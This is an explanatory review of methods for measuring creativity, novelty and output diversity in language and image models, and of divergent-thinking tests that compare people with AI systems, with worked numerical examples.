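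Comparing one model with several people is arguably unfair, because a single person who answered the same question 50 times would also repeat themselves. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people hear from many other people but tend to consult the same model. As a more even test, they also compared answers from different models. These had an average similarity of 0.750, still 0.093 higher than for different people. The gap appeared in 12 of the 13 languages, but in Basque, people's answers were more alike than the models'.

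How repetitive a model appears also depends on the baseline. A model's similarity to itself is 0.857, compared with 0.11 for unrelated prompts. Human writers reach 0.657, so about three quarters of that gap would appear among them too. This estimate is rough because the two baselines come from different sets of prompts.

The human baseline has only about three answers per prompt and, like any crowdsourced collection, assumes the volunteers wrote their own text. It also covers ordinary questions to an assistant, so the gap could be larger or smaller for poems and metaphors. Still, it is the best evidence so far that the surviving effect is not just due to answering the same prompt. It also gives a reason not to use a fixed threshold for homogeneity, because changing the embedding alone raised the human figure from 0.657 to 0.727.

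### Where annotators disagree

The other half of the hivemind study concerns the scores that developers use to train models. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each of 1,250 items. Some annotators rated a single answer, while others chose between two answers to the same query. The researchers compared these judgements with three kinds of automatic score: the perplexity that 56 language models gave to each answer, the ratings of four LLM judges, and the outputs of six reward models, which are networks that learn from human choices to predict which answers people will prefer.

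For pairs of answers, the researchers defined disagreement as

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes

If 20 of 25 annotators prefer the first answer, three prefer the second and two call it a tie, disagreement is 1 − 21/25 = 0.16, because ties are split evenly between the two answers. If the votes are 10, 9 and 6, it is 1 − 13/25 = 0.48. For single answers, disagreement is the entropy of the 25 ratings.

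All three kinds of score matched the average human rating less well on items where annotators disagreed, and also when Jiang and colleagues kept only answers of similar quality. The researchers think this is because developers train reward models mostly on clear differences that most people agree about.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when the answers being compared have similar true ratings. If the true average ratings of a set of answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, and individual annotators differ from the true average with a standard deviation of 1, then an average over 25 annotators has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. Even a judge that knew every true average would correlate with the measured averages at only 0.97. If a subset of similar answers on which people disagree has a standard deviation of 0.2 between answers and 1.5 between annotators, the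 standard error is 0.3 and the perfect judge's correlation falls to 0.55. Finding out how much of the drop is due to the reward models would require comparing their correlations with the correlation between two halves of the annotators on the same items.

The more worrying result is that reward models gave different scores to answers that people liked equally well. The formula for reward training with a penalty, from the previous section, shows how a small scoring error of this kind can make a model's answers much less varied. Suppose a model uses the river in 60% of its metaphors and the thief in 40%, and people like both equally. If the reward model gives both the same score, training leaves the split as it is. If it mistakenly scores the river 0.2 higher, the river's share rises to 80% with a penalty strength of 0.2, and to 92% with a strength of 0.1.

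### What changed in the paper

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* dates from 6 October 2026, about a year after the first and a few weeks after the re-examination. Jiang and colleagues softened their wording on three of the disputed points: the two clusters of time metaphors, the use of random pairs as a reference, and the need for training-level remedies. They did not cite the re-examination, so it is unclear whether they were responding to it.

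The measurements remain, including the 79% figure and the overlap between models, and the effect is still described as "pronounced". The limitations section still refers to a "dichotomy" between river and weaver, with the caveats that this may oversimplify and that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. According to the same section, the study does not establish why models converge.

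### Preference training

One suspected cause is preference training. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and others, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less diverse than supervised fine-tuning (in which a model learns from example answers) did. Jiang and colleagues list later work on the question, including Peter West and Christopher Potts's 2025 paper *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. By 2026 the idea was close to a consensus. Singla and colleagues write in their overview of a workshop on creativity that training after pretraining typically improves accuracy but reduces diversity. Liwei Jiang co-wrote the overview, so it is not an independent judgement on the hivemind.

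The multilingual study adds some indirect evidence. The Aya Expanse models, tuned to follow instructions in many languages, gave less varied answers in most languages than the OLMo 2 and Mistral models. Davey and colleagues speculate that OLMo 2 and Mistral had less intensive preference training. But the model families also differ in size and pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

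They also found that the gap between a model and the human baseline tended to be larger in languages the model translated well. They interpret this as a trade-off between performance and diversity, but part of the pattern arises because the smallest models, such as Gemma 3 270M, broke down in Japanese and Basque and wrote incoherent strings of characters, which scored as highly diverse. Any training that stops a model from writing nonsense will lower its measured diversity, just as correcting wrong images did for image generators. A fair test would compare the same model before and after preference training and count variety only among answers people consider good.

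Researchers have also tried to change the training itself. Singla and colleagues describe a talk by John Joon Young Chung about a method that gives rare, high-quality examples more weight in training. If it works on open-ended queries, it would provide evidence that changes to training can help, which the original hivemind study lacked. Jiang and colleagues plan to test models that have had no instruction training and to measure how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each contribute.

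## Images meant to be unusual: scores for novelty and typicality

FID improves as generated photographs become more like real ones, and MAUVE improves as machine text becomes more like human text. But a designer who wants a chair unlike any on sale needs a generator that departs from its training examples and still produces a chair. Scoring such a generator requires one measure of how far its output departs from those examples and another of whether the output is good.

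### Ritchie's criteria

In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007), Graeme Ritchie asks whether a program has behaved creatively on a particular occasion. He considers only what an observer can check and ignores the program's inner workings, because people usually judge human artists without knowing how their minds worked.

A program's inspiring set is the existing examples that influenced it, whether the program uses them as data or its designer had them in mind. People rate each result from 0 to 1 for typicality (the extent to which it belongs to the intended kind) and value (how good it is). For a joke-writing program, raters might answer "is this a joke?" and "how funny is it?"

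Ritchie doesn't ask anyone to rate novelty. A result can be novel by having low typicality or by lying outside the inspiring set. From the ratings he builds 18 criteria, each an average or a proportion that should exceed some pass mark. One of the most demanding is

(new results that are both good and untypical) / (all new results)

where "new" means outside the inspiring set.

Suppose a program has 500 photographs of chairs as its inspiring set and draws ten chairs. Chair 1 is an exact copy of a photograph, chair 8 is a seat of woven roots, and chair 10 is a grey smear.

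| Chair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Value | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

An evaluator must choose the typicality below which a chair is untypical and the value above which it is good.

| Typicality threshold | Value threshold | Good, out of all 10 | Good, out of the untypical | Good and untypical, out of the 9 new |
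|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 40% | 40% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 40% | 33% | 11% |

With a pass mark of 20% in the last column, the program passes under three of the five pairs of thresholds. More chairs count as good when the value threshold is lowered, and fewer count as untypical when the typicality threshold is lowered. With both thresholds at 0.3, only the smear counts as untypical, and it doesn't count as good.

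The choice of threshold also changed the scores of a real program, WASP, which writes four-line Spanish stanzas. Ritchie reports an evaluation by Pablo Gervás in which volunteers rated 168 of them. The share of stanzas counted as good was 24% with a value threshold of 0.7, 50% with 0.5 and 68% with 0.3. Lowering only the value threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 raised the share of untypical stanzas counted as good from 12% to 45%.

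Ritchie suggests taking thresholds from people's ratings of human-made work, or dropping the pass marks and reporting the proportions as a profile. He also objects to researchers applying all the criteria as a checklist, since he meant them as a repertoire to choose from. Some criteria call for typical results and others for untypical ones, so no program could do well on all of them.

Ritchie also objects to the evaluation of Divago, a program that blends concepts. Its evaluators computed typicality automatically, as closeness to the inspiring set. Ritchie points out that this merges typicality with similarity to the inspiring set, which he had kept separate. The chair of woven roots may be far from all 500 photographs and still plainly be a chair.

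He acknowledges that his criteria also have a weakness. They treat only exact copies of items in the inspiring set as known, so an image of a chair that differs from a photograph in the set by one pixel counts as new. He suggests defining a distance between artefacts and treating everything within a certain distance of the inspiring set as known.

### A random program that passes

Ritchie also concedes that his framework does not exclude random generation. Ventura addresses this in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* with an imaginary program called RASTER. It fills a grid of 450 × 350 pixels with random black and white dots, compares the result with a random picture from the web, and repeats both steps until the two nearly match, so every picture it returns is recognisable.

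RASTER has no inspiring set and needs only one rating, for how recognisable its pictures are. This makes most of the 18 criteria redundant or meaningless, and RASTER passes the three that remain. A second version, which starts from example pictures, passes six out of seven. Ventura is sure that RASTER is not creative and suggests two further tests, for efficiency and for the variety of criteria that a program meets. RASTER would certainly fail on efficiency, because there are 2^157,500 possible pictures of this size.

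RASTER's pictures are also near-copies of pictures on the web. They count as new only because those web pictures are not in the program's inspiring set.

### Creative Adversarial Networks

Elgammal, Liu and colleagues at Rutgers University (2017), in *CAN*, trained a generator partly to depart from known styles. They drew on the psychologist Colin Martindale, who held that audiences get used to existing art, so artists keep making their work more stimulating. These increases must be small, because people dislike art that is too strange.

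An ordinary GAN trained on paintings learns to imitate paintings. A Creative Adversarial Network (CAN) gives the second network, which detects fakes, another task: sorting paintings into 25 styles such as Baroque and Pop Art. The generator earns one reward when the second network accepts its image as art and another when that network cannot tell which style the image belongs to. The penalty for having a recognisable style is

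penalty = −Σ [(1/K) ln pₖ + (1 − 1/K) ln(1 − pₖ)]

where K is the number of styles and pₖ is the probability that the second network gives to style k. With only two styles, the penalty is 1.39 if the network gives each a probability of 0.5, 2.41 if the split is 0.9 to 0.1, and 4.62 if it is 0.99 to 0.01.

Elgammal and colleagues trained the system on 75,753 paintings. Its pictures were mostly abstract, with no recognisable figures, possibly because it had failed to learn to paint them. To check, the researchers removed the reward for ambiguous style. The system then produced hazy portraits and landscapes, so the reward had pushed it away from familiar subjects. Art history students compared pairs of pictures from the two versions and judged the one made with the reward more novel 59% of the time.

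### What the raters were judging

In the best-known test, 18 online participants saw pictures one at a time and said whether an artist or a computer had made each. The human-made pictures were 25 Abstract Expressionist paintings and 25 works shown at the Art Basel fair in 2016. In a second test, participants first rated each picture from 1 to 5 for qualities such as novelty, then said whether an artist or a computer had made it.

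| Pictures | "By an artist", question asked first | "By an artist", question asked last | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 75% | 3.27 |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% | 3.08 |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% | 3.03 |
| Art Basel | 41% | 48% | 2.69 |

Press coverage focused on the comparison with Art Basel. Hyperallergic's headline, *Humans Prefer Computer-Generated Paintings to Those at Art Basel*, is accurate, since participants' average liking score was 3.2 out of 5 for CAN's pictures and 2.8 for the Art Basel works. But the Abstract Expressionist works averaged 3.3, so the article's claim that people largely preferred the machine's work to human work goes too far.

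Elgammal and colleagues raise the main objection themselves: a system that copied human art perfectly would score higher when people are asked whether a human made the picture. They reply that neither their system nor the GAN copied anything, but the test would still give a higher score to a system that did. Whether a picture looks human-made is closer to Ritchie's typicality than to novelty.

The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. Moving the question to the end raised the score of the same CAN pictures by 22 percentage points, more than CAN's lead over the ordinary GAN in either test. In the first test, the GAN's images were a quarter as wide as CAN's before enlargement, which probably made them look worse. The researchers also left out Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, to avoid giving the answer away. This makes the comparison with abstract machine pictures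 fairer, but removes the clearest signs that a person made the work.

In a third test, participants rated CAN's pictures as more intentional (3.3) than either set of human paintings (2.8 and 2.5). The program had no intentions of the kind a painter has, so participants must have been responding to composition. Elgammal and colleagues leave open whether participants preferred CAN's pictures because of a taste for older styles. If that was the reason, the result would be evidence against the pictures' originality.

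Ian Bogost, quoted in Boing Boing, objected to the underlying theory that art advances by small changes to known styles. He called it "a convenient take" because any machine-learning method has to start from a particular set of examples.

Coleman, Achlioptas and Elhoseiny (2019), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Likeability for Machine-Generated Art*, asked 13 professional artists to judge 120 pictures, half of them from a retrained CAN. The best machine picture won 75% of the artists' votes, level with the third-best human one. They also had 82 crowdworkers rate the pictures, and used 60% of the pictures to identify the workers who disagreed most with the artists. Excluding those workers improved the crowd's agreement with the artists on the other 40%. This is a cheap way to approximate expert judgement on more pictures, but it measures liking, and experts, like other people, may dislike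 what is new.

### FID as a score of typicality

In *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, Song and Elgammal (2026) extend the argument to evaluation. They call FID a "typicality" metric because a generator scores better the more closely its output matches the distribution of existing images, and they say that systems with better FIDs are less likely to produce innovative results. They use "typicality" to mean closeness to known examples, the meaning Ritchie rejected for Divago.

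The arithmetic supports the first half of the claim. Suppose again that one number describes each image, and that real images have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A generator makes ordinary images nine times out of ten, and the rest cluster around 4, far from almost everything in the reference set. The mean is then 0.4 and the spread about 1.56, so the Fréchet distance is 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48. The generator from the section on FID whose images were all slightly too bright scored only 0.25, so FID would rank it higher whether the unusual images were all masterpieces or all broken.

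The second half of the claim, that a good FID goes with a lack of innovation, is less secure because Song and Elgammal did not test it. In the example, the distance is only 0.007 when one image in a hundred is unusual, so a generator could make an occasional masterpiece with little effect on its score. The penalty also depends on the reference images, and Lee and Pak advise reporting how dispersed those images are.

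If FID measures typicality, a high value might indicate novelty. *Toward A Neuro-inspired Creative Decoder* (2019) used it this way, as did Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models*. Their method, C3, strengthens some of an image generator's internal signals when the prompt asks for something like "a creative chair". They compared the results with the generator's ordinary chairs and treated a higher FID as better, but only up to the FID of a neighbouring kind of object, such as sofas, because images beyond that limit may no longer show chairs.

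Averaged over five kinds of object, C3 raised the FID of Stable Diffusion XL's images from 128 to 158, below the limit of 248. ConceptLab, an earlier method that searches for new members of a category by avoiding the known ones, reached 251, and Han and colleagues suggest that its images may count as different objects. The 3-point excess over the limit is meaningless because the values varied between objects by about 35 to 61 points. Each FID also came from only 100 images, far too few for a reliable estimate.

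People ranked the methods differently. They gave two versions of C3 average novelty ratings of 4.12 and 3.79, against 3.65 for ConceptLab, although those versions had FIDs of only about 164. Evidently, people do not always find an image more novel when it is further from ordinary chairs.

### Searching for improbable images

Song and Elgammal score the novelty of each image by its rarity. They start with Kandinsky 2.1, which turns a prompt into a CLIP embedding and then generates an image from it.

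1. The program makes 5,000 embeddings for an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a handbag", and compresses each from 768 numbers to 50.
2. It fits a Gaussian to them. The novelty of an image x is −log P(x), where P is its probability density under this Gaussian.
3. It adjusts the generator so that its embeddings become less probable.

With 50 numbers per image, an ordinary image lies about seven standard deviations from the centre (√50 ≈ 7.1), so only a larger distance is rare. The Gaussian also describes only the images Kandinsky tends to generate, so a handbag that is rare among them could be common in shops.

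Two checks protect validity. An anchor requires the embedding to stay close to CLIP's embedding of the prompt. Every 25 steps, a multimodal language model also checks whether an image still shows a handbag, and the run stops if the answer is no. Song and Elgammal report no diversity score.

When participants chose the more creative of two sets of images, 70.8% preferred the new method's aliens to ConceptLab's and 75% preferred its vehicles. In another experiment, the researchers switched off both checks and had people rate aliens as training continued. Ratings started at 1, rose to about 4 and then fell to 0. Song and Elgammal interpret this as the curve psychologists expect, in which people like moderate novelty best. But a rating of 0 meant that the image no longer showed an alien, so part of the fall is due to the aliens disappearing.

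The researchers concede that neither rarity nor the anchor is enough. In a run on fruit without the language model's check, the program satisfied the anchor by scattering small fruit motifs over a picture whose main subject had become a human figure. When it made handbags, it first lowered their probability by changing the background in ways that people found unattractive. The researchers had to mark that region as one to avoid, then a second region with an ugly style, before the program found new shapes and colours.

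### Steering away from familiar names

*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves the generator unchanged. At each denoising step, a vision-language model labels the object in a rough preview of the image, for example "cat". The program adds the label to a list of things to avoid, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. This steers the image towards the prompt, such as "a new type of pet", and away from everything on the list.

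One of their novelty scores, relative typicality, compares the image's CLIP embedding with those of written descriptions:

100 × (similarity to "a photo of a pet" − highest similarity to any known kind of pet)

An image with a similarity of 0.28 to "pet" and 0.26 to "cat", the closest known kind, scores 2. The other score is the share of images that GPT-4o cannot assign to a known kind. The validity measures are CLIP similarity to the prompt and the share of images for which GPT-4o answers yes to "Is this a pet?" The diversity measures are the Vendi Score and the total variance of the embeddings.

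The table shows most of these scores, averaged over four categories, alongside ratings from 25 participants on a scale from 1 to 5. The participants saw eight categories, so the scores and ratings are not exactly matched. "Prompting" means asking Stable Diffusion 3.5 for something creative or new.

| Method | Relative typicality | GPT-4o: unknown kind | Vendi Score | GPT-4o: valid | People: novelty | People: validity |
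|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.64 | 6.5% | 3.17 | 100% | – | – |
| Prompting | 1.65 | 23.0% | 3.14 | 93.3% | 1.75 | 4.89 |
| C3 | 1.08 | 23.3% | 4.73 | 89.5% | 2.93 | 3.95 |
| ConceptLab | 1.92 | 23.8% | 5.12 | 86.2% | 3.50 | 3.95 |
| Golan and colleagues | 2.10 | 40.1% | 5.48 | 91.7% | 4.55 | 4.50 |

The new method leads on both novelty scores and in people's novelty ratings, but the scores and ratings disagree further down the ranking. C3's images score lower on relative typicality than plain pictures of ordinary objects, and GPT-4o classifies them at least as easily as images made by prompting, yet people rated them far more novel than the prompted images. Golan and colleagues describe C3 as changing mainly colour and texture, which may explain the disagreement. A cat with glass fur is unusual but still a cat, and both scores measure only how far an image departs from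 named kinds of things.

The new method also has an advantage on these scores because it works by avoiding whatever a vision-language model can name. The human ratings are better evidence, but every pair that participants saw included one of the new method's images, so they rated the other methods only in direct comparison with it.

Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores "have known limitations for creative outputs", but defend them as consistent baselines. They don't try to maximise CLIP similarity, since an image of a creative pet may deserve a lower score than one of a typical cat. Training ConceptLab to do well on CLIP's measure gave it the highest similarity among the creative methods, but also led it to make cups that could not hold a drink and sofas without seats.

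### Original or merely odd

A distance measures how far an image lies from known examples, but not in which direction. A handbag with a new shape and an ordinary handbag against a garish background receive the same rarity score if they are equally improbable.

Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026), in *Estimating Image Creativity*, tested whether a distance-based score follows people's sense of novelty. Eleven participants rated 45 pictures from the internet on a scale from 1 to 7. A program then scored how anomalous each picture was compared with the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10. For pictures with novelty levels from 1 to 5, the average anomaly scores were 0.64, 0.63, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.51, so the most novel pictures were scored as the least anomalous. CIFAR-10 may be partly responsible, because its ten kinds of animal and vehicle are a poor sample of what people see every day. The experiment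 is evidence against this combination of method and reference set, but it doesn't rule out distance-based scores in general.

Distance doesn't have to detect broken results, because a separate test can remove them before distance ranks the rest. *CreativeBench* (2026) does this for computer code by multiplying novelty by quality, where quality depends on whether the code runs correctly. A novel program that fails scores zero, and the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with experts' rankings. Images have no equivalent of running the code. A yes-or-no question about the subject can reject a human figure when the system is meant to generate fruit, but it would accept the handbag with the garish background, which people rejected.

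*Creativity Refined*, by Dorin and Korb, removes value from the definition of creativity and calls a procedure creative if it makes things that were improbable under earlier methods. On this view, an odd image can be fully creative whether or not anyone likes it. This is the strongest defence of a rarity score, but it requires comparison with all earlier methods, which current scores don't make. Song and Elgammal's score compares images with 5,000 embeddings from one generator.

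Chhetri and colleagues asked their participants how they had judged novelty. The answers mentioned whether a picture was familiar or unique, whether its background was plain or real, and whether it looked artificial. The researchers put these reasons into a prompt for a vision-language model instead of measuring distance. Of their three approaches, only this one predicted the ratings accurately. Such a model can draw on what it has learned about everyday life, which a distance from a few thousand images leaves out.

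The participants' ratings of novelty and creativity also correlated at 0.71, though the same people gave both ratings to the same pictures, which tends to raise the correlation. No picture had an average novelty rating above 5 out of 7, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would judge the extreme images that these generators aim for.

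## Divergent-thinking tests: where automatic scoring matches people

Novelty is easier to score in short written ideas than in pictures, which can be unusual in many ways. Since the 1960s, psychologists have used short written ideas to test divergent thinking, the ability to find many different answers to an open question, and have kept tens of thousands of answers with people's ratings.

### Uses for a brick

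The Alternate Uses Task gives people two or three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Ismayilzada and colleagues list four measures that researchers use to score both this task and the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a longer set of exercises. Fluency is the number of relevant ideas, flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into, originality is how unusual they are, and elaboration is how detailed they are.

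Suppose someone gives four uses for a brick, and trained raters score the originality of each from 1 to 5.

| Idea | Category | Originality | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Building | 1 | 3 |
| Build a barbecue | Building | 1 | 3 |
| Hold a door open | Weight | 2 | 4 |
| Grind it into red powder and paint a sign with it | Art material | 4 | 11 |

Fluency is 4, flexibility is 3, and elaboration, measured by length, is about 5 words per idea. Average originality is 2, but it would be 3 if the person had left out the first two ideas. Some researchers therefore average only each person's three most original ideas, which gives 2.3 here.

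People agree almost perfectly on the counts. In *Effects of an open-label placebo on divergent thinking performance* (2026), two raters counted categories with a reliability of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. Originality is harder to score because raters have to weigh how uncommon, remote from the object and clever an idea is. It also takes the most work, and tired raters become less consistent, so most attempts at automation have concentrated on originality.

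### Distance from the object

The older automatic method scores an idea by its semantic distance from the object, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, give the example of a shovel used to fling tennis balls for a dog. The angle between the two embeddings is 68 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.37 and the semantic distance is 0.63.

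Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, built a free web tool for this calculation and tested it on three existing sets of answers. They estimated what the scores from five embedding models had in common, did the same for the human raters' scores, and correlated the two estimates.

| Participants | Objects | Correlation between distance and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
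| 171 | Box and rope | 0.91 |
| 142 | Box and rope | 0.75 |
| 133 | Brick | 0.45 |

These figures are higher than a user of the tool would see for a single idea, because the method removes much of the noise in each rater and embedding model and compares people's overall scores. In the first set, a single embedding model's scores for the box correlated with a single rater's at only 0.21 to 0.48, while pairs of raters correlated at 0.54 to 0.74.

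The result also depends on how the program combines the words of an answer into one embedding. When Beaty and Johnson added the word embeddings, the correlation with human ratings in the first set was −0.37, so ideas that people rated higher tended to score lower. Multiplying the embeddings entry by entry raised the correlation to 0.91. Length explains much of the difference. People gave longer answers higher ratings, and longer answers got higher distances with multiplication but lower ones with addition. Beaty and Johnson chose multiplication partly because it matched the ratings, but it also worked on the other two sets, so the match was not just luck.

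Semantic distance measures novelty better than it measures creativity. In another test, 62 people each supplied creative verbs to go with nouns, and raters scored the verbs. Distance correlated at 0.73 with rated novelty, 0.49 with creativity and −0.81 with appropriateness. A verb with no connection to its noun would therefore score high on distance, although a rater would reject it.

### Scorers trained on human ratings

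A newer method trains a language model on objects, ideas for using them and people's ratings of those ideas, so that it can predict ratings for ideas it has not seen. The best-known scorer of this kind is Ocsai, by Peter Organisciak and colleagues. According to Open Creativity Scoring, the site that hosts it, they evaluated it in 2023 on more than 27,000 responses from nine studies and found correlations with human raters of up to 0.81. Domanti and colleagues give a correlation of 0.20 for semantic distance. Both figures are for single ideas, so the 0.20 is not comparable with Beaty and Johnson's 0.91.

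Organisciak and colleagues measured the 0.81 on responses held back from the same collection they used for training. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, ran a harder test on about 48,500 German responses from eight other studies. Ocsai correlated with the average human rating at 0.66, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4, which had instructions but no special training, and 0.46 for CLAUS, another trained scorer. Ocsai's correlation varied by object and study, from 0.43 for car tyres to 0.91 for a brick.

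Ocsai's correlation of 0.66 is about what one more human rater would achieve in the study where raters agreed least, and lower than one would achieve in the study where they agreed most. The average of three raters had a reliability of 0.79 in the first study and 0.90 in the second. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.55 and 0.75 respectively. Another rater of the same standard would then correlate with the three-person average at about √(0.55 × 0.79) = 0.66 in the first study and √(0.75 × 0.90) = 0.82 in the second.

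Saretzki and colleagues similarly think an automatic scorer can replace a single human rater, but not necessarily a whole panel. In the five studies with at least three raters, they treated each scorer as another member of the panel. Ocsai was the most consistent member in two studies and the least consistent in one, while CLAUS was the least consistent in four.

### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in 2021, asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. It needs no raters, because the score is 100 times the average semantic distance over all pairs of words:

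score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))

Ten words make 45 pairs, although researchers often score only the first seven valid words. The example below uses four words and invented distances.

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| hammer, nail | 0.35 |
| hammer, justice | 0.85 |
| hammer, ocean | 0.90 |
| nail, justice | 0.88 |
| nail, ocean | 0.90 |
| justice, ocean | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.78 |

The score is 78. Replacing "nail" with "laughter", which is 0.90 from "hammer", 0.80 from "justice" and 0.85 from "ocean", would raise the average distance to 0.85 and the score to 85. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 80.9 over 26,585 people, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so a gain of 7 points is about one standard deviation. One word affects the score less in a full list of ten, where it belongs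 to 9 of the 45 pairs, than in this list of four, where it belongs to 3 of the 6.

No one rates the words, so the test's scores can't be compared with human ratings as Ocsai's can. The evidence for the test is its correlation with other tests, including 0.32 to 0.51 with the Alternate Uses Task.

### Average people and the best people

Early comparisons between people and language models favoured the models. PsyPost's *AI scores in the top percentile of creative thinking* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for originality on a Torrance test, marked by trained reviewers who did not know that some of the tests came from a machine. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared people and GPT-4 on the Alternate Uses Task with about seven ideas each, and GPT-4's ideas had greater semantic distances.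 Equal numbers matter because a model can produce ideas almost without limit, which is why Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, consider fluency less informative for models.

*Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with chatbots. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best people did better than the averages suggest. A 2025 replication, *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, again found chatbots ahead on average, but people's best ideas caught up when people had more time and better instructions. It also reports low agreement between its raters, so small differences in its ratings mean little.

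The largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), compares models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. Several models scored above the human average, but none matched the average of the top half of people. At its highest temperature setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, above 72% of people.

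These two results are consistent because a model can beat most people and still score below the average of the top half. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, higher than about 79% of people. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers selected the best human answers but averaged all of a model's answers. To learn whether the best people beat a model's best answers, they would have to select the model's best answers too.

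Zhuo and colleagues gave the test 700 times to each of 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Scores rose with model size and then levelled off, and the pattern held at other temperatures. They conclude that size alone may not keep improving divergent creativity. The test itself could cause part of the levelling off, since ten words can only be so far apart in meaning.

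### Length, odd words and a simple algorithm

Domanti and colleagues collected 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork, all in Italian, from 81 students and 81 sessions with ChatGPT-4o. The students averaged 15.6 ideas each, and ChatGPT-4o averaged 43.8 per session. Two trained raters scored every idea without knowing its source. The researchers then scored the ideas with Ocsai, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o, and repeated this after cutting each answer down to its core idea. For example, an answer about filling a shoe with sand and pebbles and raking it with toothpicks would become "portable Zen garden".

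The table shows average originality on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the ideas | People, full answers | Ocsai, full answers | Ocsai, core ideas | ChatGPT-4o as judge, full answers | ChatGPT-4o as judge, core ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More creative half of students | 2.11 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.99 | 2.87 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 2.06 |
| Less creative half of students | 1.96 | 2.62 | 2.46 | 2.37 | 2.04 |

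When scoring full answers, all three automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT-4o above both the more creative and the less creative half of the students, whereas people ranked it between the two. When the answers were reduced to their core ideas, the scorers ranked the more creative students above ChatGPT-4o, although with Ocsai the lead was too small to be sure of. Domanti and colleagues call the scorers' preference for ChatGPT-4o's full answers a self-preference bias. Length is the better explanation, because the preference shrank or reversed once the extra detail was removed, and because CLAUS, which uses a different kind of language model, showed the same preference.

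The evidence that length misleads the scorers is limited because the human raters never scored the shortened ideas. Beaty and Johnson's raters also preferred longer answers, so a scorer that rewards detail may be matching human judgment. Domanti and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Ocsai still scored machine ideas higher than human ones after the same shortening. The students in the top half were selected for their high scores, which accounts for some of their lead over ChatGPT-4o.

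Ocsai's correlation with the human raters was 0.59 on the students' ideas but only 0.28 on all the ideas together. Part of the drop is probably because the raters gave 98% of ChatGPT-4o's ideas a score of 2 or less, which left few differences for a scorer to match. Still, a scorer validated on human answers may not work as well on a model's.

Wording also affects semantic distance. Koivisto and Grassini had to edit their data because the abbreviation "DIY" distorted the distances, and the chatbots wrote it 14 times, compared with twice for the 256 people.

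The Divergent Association Task is even easier to game. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a greedy algorithm that picks words by their embedding distances, making the best available choice at each step. It scored 94.1, against an average of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. The algorithm has access to the distances that determine the score. People don't, but a language model may have learned similar distances in training or memorised a list of distant words.

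GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also scored higher when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told them to choose words with varied etymologies. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its answers and GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90%, which suggests that the models draw on a stock list. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of answers. However, GPT-4 repeated itself less and scored higher as temperature rose, so a stock list cannot fully explain its scores.

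### Do the tests predict achievement?

The strongest evidence that these tests measure creativity in people comes from Torrance's long-running study. According to Beaty and Johnson, children who did well on the tests reported more creative accomplishments as adults, and a follow-up after 50 years confirmed the link. They also cite several studies that found moderate to large correlations between scores on the Alternate Uses Task and achievement in the arts and sciences.

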